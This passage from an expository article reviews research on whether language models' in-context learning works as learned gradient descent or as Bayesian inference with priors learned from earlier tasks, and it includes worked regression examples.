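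*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why carrying knowledge from one part of a prompt to another may be difficult. The researchers assigned random words to the cells of a hidden grid and showed models a long walk through it, one word per step. The models' internal activity came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it, and asked them to apply it to a new word.

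Open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly failed, reaching about 40 percent at best on the smaller grid. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates, some of them scored above 75 percent. They could often work out the rule, and they had picked up the grid, but they did not reliably use the grid to find the rule. The most advanced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, had only partial success. Both parts of the prompt concern the same words and the same grid, so this is not a series of separate tasks. But it shows that a model may make little use of information it has extracted from its context when it moves to the next problem.

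### Agents trained over repeated attempts

Some recent work trains models to improve from one attempt to the next, which seems like the same effect. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with rewards based on success across up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote about what had gone wrong and started again from the same position. In the game Minesweeper, it succeeded 44.1 percent of the time on the first attempt and 74.4 percent within three. The best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning started higher, at 52.0 percent, but reached only 55.1 percent within three attempts.

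These experiments lack both defining features of meta-in-context learning. The researchers changed the model's weights to make it better at using earlier attempts, and those attempts were at the same task. Knowing where a mine exploded directly helps on the next try at the same board, so the improvement over three attempts is learning within a task. The same is true of *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, where each test also gives the model three attempts at one maze or one code-breaking puzzle.

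Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tested whether a language model with fixed weights could do better on new tasks by carrying over a refined instruction rather than examples. They treated each user as a separate task, such as predicting how that person would rate products. An automatic search refined one shared instruction for summarizing a user's history, keeping the versions that worked best across a group of users. On 200 new users in each of two benchmarks, the refined instruction did no better than the handwritten original.

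This has little direct bearing on GPT-3's results because the prompt for a new user never contained the earlier users' data, but the study's main control is still relevant. Byrne and colleagues repeated the search with each user's history swapped for someone else's, so the search couldn't learn how to fit a summary to a person. The resulting instruction worked about as well as the original.

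## Does the effect show that in-context learning is learned optimization?

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether earlier tasks can improve "the learning algorithm implemented through in-context learning". The phrase implies that the network contains such an algorithm. One influential view, known as learned optimization, is that training gives the network an optimization procedure that fits a small internal model to the examples in the prompt.

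The claim that in-context learning is learned optimization is different from the claim that a trained system pursues an objective of its own, though the two are easy to confuse. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. The idea worries safety researchers because the optimizer's objective may differ from the one its developers intended. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) use the term more narrowly, for a transformer that fits a model to the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. The objective is then just the prediction error on those examples. GPT-3's improvement across tasks could at most be evidence for this narrow kind of optimizer, and has no bearing on whether a system has goals of its own.

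### A gradient step in one layer

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It works out how the error would change with each weight and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Take a model that predicts y = wx and has half the summed squared error as its loss. One step of size η changes w to

w + η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the new weight is η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

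An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies a "query" from the current position by a "key" from each other position, and the results determine how much of each position's "value" goes into the sum. If the query is x, the keys are the earlier inputs and the values are the earlier outputs, the layer computes Σ yᵢ(xᵢx). Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3. The layer adds 2 × 3 and 4 × 6 to get 30. Multiplying by η = 0.2 gives 6, which is correct for y = 2x, while η = 0.1 gives 3, halfway from zero to the right answer. The network's weights don't change.

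von Oswald and colleagues worked this out for models with many inputs. Their version needs linear attention, which leaves out a normalizing step, the softmax, that ordinary transformers apply. They then trained a single layer of this kind on random regression problems, most of them with ten inputs and ten examples. The trained layer did exactly as well as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the construction apart from differences in scale that cancel out. Training had also found the step size that worked best on average for these problems. Networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent by adjusting for the curvature of the loss, which lets them take suitable steps in steep and shallow directions alike. Researchers call this preconditioning, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies how training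 can produce it.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a more realistic network, a standard transformer with 22 million weights, to learn linear functions of 20 inputs from examples. Least squares can recover such a function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1. But many procedures lead to the least-squares answer, including gradient descent with enough steps, so we can't tell from the low error which one the network used.

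### Do language models work this way?

These networks trained only on regression problems, whereas language models train on text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that proving suitable weights exist does not show that training on text produces them. They note that researchers disagree even about small transformers. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* found that only the smaller networks behaved like gradient descent, while the larger ones behaved like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues hold that larger networks still use gradient descent, but on transformed data.

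Shen and colleagues examined LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. Its key and query matrices are far less sparse than those in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, where more than 99.99 percent of the entries would be zero. This is weak evidence that LLaMA doesn't implement the construction, because only certain products of the matrices have to match it, and many different matrices have the same product.

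Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Reordering the same eight examples changed LLaMA's predictions, and changed them more than it changed the predictions of gradient-descent variants that are sensitive to order. This sensitivity rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not a rough approximation to it.

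Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA on the examples, changing its weights by gradient descent, and compared it with the original model given the same examples in a prompt. The most likely next words from the fine-tuned and prompted models overlapped less than those from two prompts with the examples in different orders. On a news-sorting task, fine-tuning reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69 percent, roughly what prompting achieved with a few. However, the researchers could fine-tune only the whole model or parts of single layers, while the theory concerns a small internal model that nobody has located in LLaMA. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against a hidden optimizer. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

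More recent results look like support for the optimization view but are hard to interpret. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer's output is identical to that of a particular change in its weights. Let a be the attention layer's output for the last word without the context, and a + d its output with the context. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. Adding

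ΔW = W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W has the same effect as the context, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d). As the prompt grows word by word, ΔW changes too, and Dherin and colleagues show that these changes have the form of gradient descent.

However, the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of changes can be written as gradient descent if the loss can change at each step. The theorem therefore cannot show that training gave a model an optimizer. Their experiments on transformers trained on linear functions are more informative, because the implied changes closely tracked those of real fine-tuning. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the theorem to the designs of Llama and Gemma models, but the implied change differs from one word to the next,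 so it does not produce a single updated model that could answer every question about the task.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, make a similar argument for prompts in which each example has a score, a setup closer to the slot-machine task. They show that attention can perform an update like that of REINFORCE, a standard method for learning from rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, but in real language models, attention to an example correlated strongly with its score.

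Transformers might instead learn a procedure with no familiar name. Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, trained one transformer on three types of classification task, each with a different best algorithm. The transformer did about as well on each type as the algorithm specialized for it. It could also solve a fourth type it had not been trained on, so it was not simply choosing among the three algorithms. None of the training tasks was designed for a gradient-based learner, so the experiment tests gradient descent only indirectly.

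### Predictions for a steep machine

In the function task, we can work out what different learners would predict. Suppose the twenty points from the first four machines lie close to y = −2x − 100. The first point from machine 5 is x = 50, y = −300, which is 100 below that line. The learner must then predict y for x = 80.

The attention layer described above sums over every pair in the prompt, whichever machine it came from, so an optimizer that works this way pools the data. Fitting one line to all 21 points gives a prediction of about −265, close to the −260 it would have predicted without the new point. If some other part of the network restricts the sum to machine 5, the optimizer no longer pools, but as long as it always starts from the same weights, it also gains nothing from the earlier machines and so cannot produce the meta effect.

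A hierarchical learner uses the earlier machines to estimate both the average line and how much slopes and intercepts vary. If it assigns high probability to intercepts near −100, it will attribute the low value to a slope of −4.

| Learner | Prediction at x = 80 |
|---|---|
| Pools all 21 points | −265 |
| Uses only the new point, with the default prior of the 2023 baseline | −480 |
| Has learned that intercepts stay near −100 | −420 |
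| Has learned that slopes stay near −2 | −360 |

The last two learners start from the same average line and differ only in what they treat as variable. In the 2023 experiment, intercepts varied very little, so −420 is the best answer. Only about one machine in 44 had a slope of −4 or steeper, so cases like this one barely affect the reported averages.

### Priors and starting points

The hierarchical learner's answer comes from a version of ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing unusual coefficients. Ordinary ridge regression penalizes distance from zero. Here the penalty is centered on m, the average slope and intercept of earlier machines. The learner chooses the coefficients w that minimize

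‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w − m‖²

and the solution is

w = m + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xm)

Each row of X holds an input and a 1 for the intercept, and y holds the outputs. λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients across machines. If the noise and coefficients are normally distributed, this estimate is exactly the average line a Bayesian learner would expect after seeing the data.

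In the example, m is (−2, −100) and λ is 1. The new point lies 100 below the expected line, and XᵀX + λI gives a divisor of 50² + 1² + 1, or 2,502. The slope therefore changes by −100 × 50 / 2,502, about −2, and the intercept by −100 / 2,502, about −0.04. Nearly all the correction goes to the slope because a small change in slope moves the line a long way at x = 50.

Gradient descent can produce the same changes in slope and intercept by starting from a slope of −2 and an intercept of −100 and taking one step of size 1/2,502 on the new point. With more points, a single step size is no longer enough, but replacing it with the matrix (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ makes the formula one step of preconditioned gradient descent from m. The prior's mean becomes the starting point, and its spread helps set the scale of the step.

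GPT-3's expectations shifted from rising to falling lines over the first few machines. One can describe this shift as a new prior or as a new starting point for an optimizer. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so behavior alone cannot distinguish the Bayesian account from the optimization account. It can show whether a learner pools information across tasks and whether its errors match those of a particular prior.

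### Transformers that learn from earlier tasks

Some transformers behave like hierarchical Bayesian learners. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and gave it 20 earlier tasks with 50 points each before the target task. The test described earlier ruled out pooling. On linear regression, the network's predictions were almost the same as those of a hierarchical Bayesian program, even though the program was given the correct form of the prior and the network had to learn it in training. In a classification version, a network that wasn't given the earlier tasks did clearly worse with five examples of the target task but had caught up by 20, as one would expect if the earlier tasks supply a prior.

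Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to predict air temperature from place, time and elevation. The loss is lower when the network gives the true temperature more probability, and it can be negative. When training covered all of 2019, adding two earlier datasets from the same region improved the loss on new data from −2.02 to −2.33. When training covered only the first half of the year and the test covered the second, the same addition worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. The earlier datasets had still helped on data from the last two weeks of June, so the failure was hard to foresee. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on relationships between datasets that no longer held in the new season. Learning from earlier tasks can therefore make predictions much worse when the tasks change in a way that training did not cover.

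These experiments show what transformers can learn from such training, not how GPT-3 improved.

Bayesian models also describe how training shapes in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on several tasks, including predicting sequences of colored balls drawn from urns. Networks trained on few urns treated each new sequence as coming from one of those urns, while networks trained on many treated any mix of colors as possible. At intermediate numbers, networks started with the general strategy and moved toward the memorized urns as training went on. The researchers predicted this behavior almost perfectly by weighing how well each strategy fits the training data against how complex it is. They call their model hierarchical, but its higher level concerns the choice of strategy during training. Each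 sequence of balls came from a single urn, so the network had no earlier tasks in its prompt to learn from.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether a Bayesian model could predict a transformer's mistakes. Their networks learned to predict sequences of symbols that two independent random processes generated side by side, under rules that stayed the same within each sequence. In the test, the rules changed partway through without warning. The Bayesian model assumed that rules never change, and it predicted that changing both processes would increase the loss by 0.345 bits per symbol, twice as much as changing one. The measured increase was 0.350 bits. Hundreds of symbols after the change, the old data still distorted the networks' predictions.

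This network pooled data across tasks, which is the right Bayesian response for a learner that assumes a single unchanging source. Evidence against pooling therefore shows only that the learner has picked up the boundaries between tasks, and does not favor the Bayesian account over the optimization account.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian behavior. The Bayesian in-context predictor minimizes squared error, so a network's excess error measures how far its predictions are from Bayesian ones. They prove limits on this excess for a simplified transformer that averages over its examples, ignoring their order, and is trained on the kinds of prompts it will face. If training mixes several types of function, such as lines and curves, uncertainty about which type the current prompt uses shrinks exponentially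 with the number of examples. Earlier tasks that reveal only the type of function would therefore help mainly with the first few predictions.

### Evidence against strict Bayesian behavior

Language models trained on text break some of the rules that an exact Bayesian learner must follow. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one of these rules, the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen ten coin flips and gives heads a 60 percent chance on the next flip. If it first generates 50 more flips and adds them to the prompt, its prediction will vary from run to run, but the average should still be 60 percent, because generated flips contain no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues found that Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the property over short sequences of generated data but drifted over longer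 ones.

The 2023 measurement of GPT-3's prior also fed the model's own answers back to it, so this kind of drift could have distorted the details of the resulting curves.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) takes such failures as a sign that Bayesian prediction depends on how a transformer was trained and is not built into its architecture. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference but argue that the size of the error matters more. After 256 random binary symbols, predictions based on Qwen2.5-7B required only 0.020 more bits per symbol than the Bayesian ones, and those based on the 14-billion-parameter version required 0.011 more.

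With that much data, however, many reasonable methods give nearly the same answer. The regression results are closer to GPT-3's function task, and there the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was 0.388 bits after 25 examples and 0.131 after 100. But GPT-3 had at most four points from the current machine for each prediction, and Chlon and colleagues' regression results don't include cases with so few examples. They did find that with little data, the model's predictions of symbols were closer to Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies. However, observed frequencies are a weak baseline because they give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared.

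### Is the improvement recursive?

According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, in-context learning can be "recursively improved via in-context learning itself", and Wakayama and Suzuki cite the study as evidence of "recursive adaptation". A recursive process applies to its own results, potentially many times. The experiments show one such application, in which learning from several tasks improves learning on the next. Lampinen and colleagues describe the study more precisely as adding one more outer loop.

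Testing for a further level of learning would require several families of tasks in one prompt. The model might work through five straight lines, then five curves, then five waves, and researchers would check whether it adapted to each new family faster than to the last. The 2023 experiments did not measure this.

The learning procedure may not have improved even at the one level they measured, since a better prior can also lower error. The benefit is also limited, because once a learner knows the distribution of machines, seeing more machines from that distribution cannot improve its first guess on the next one. In open-ended self-improvement, by contrast, each gain would make further gains easier.
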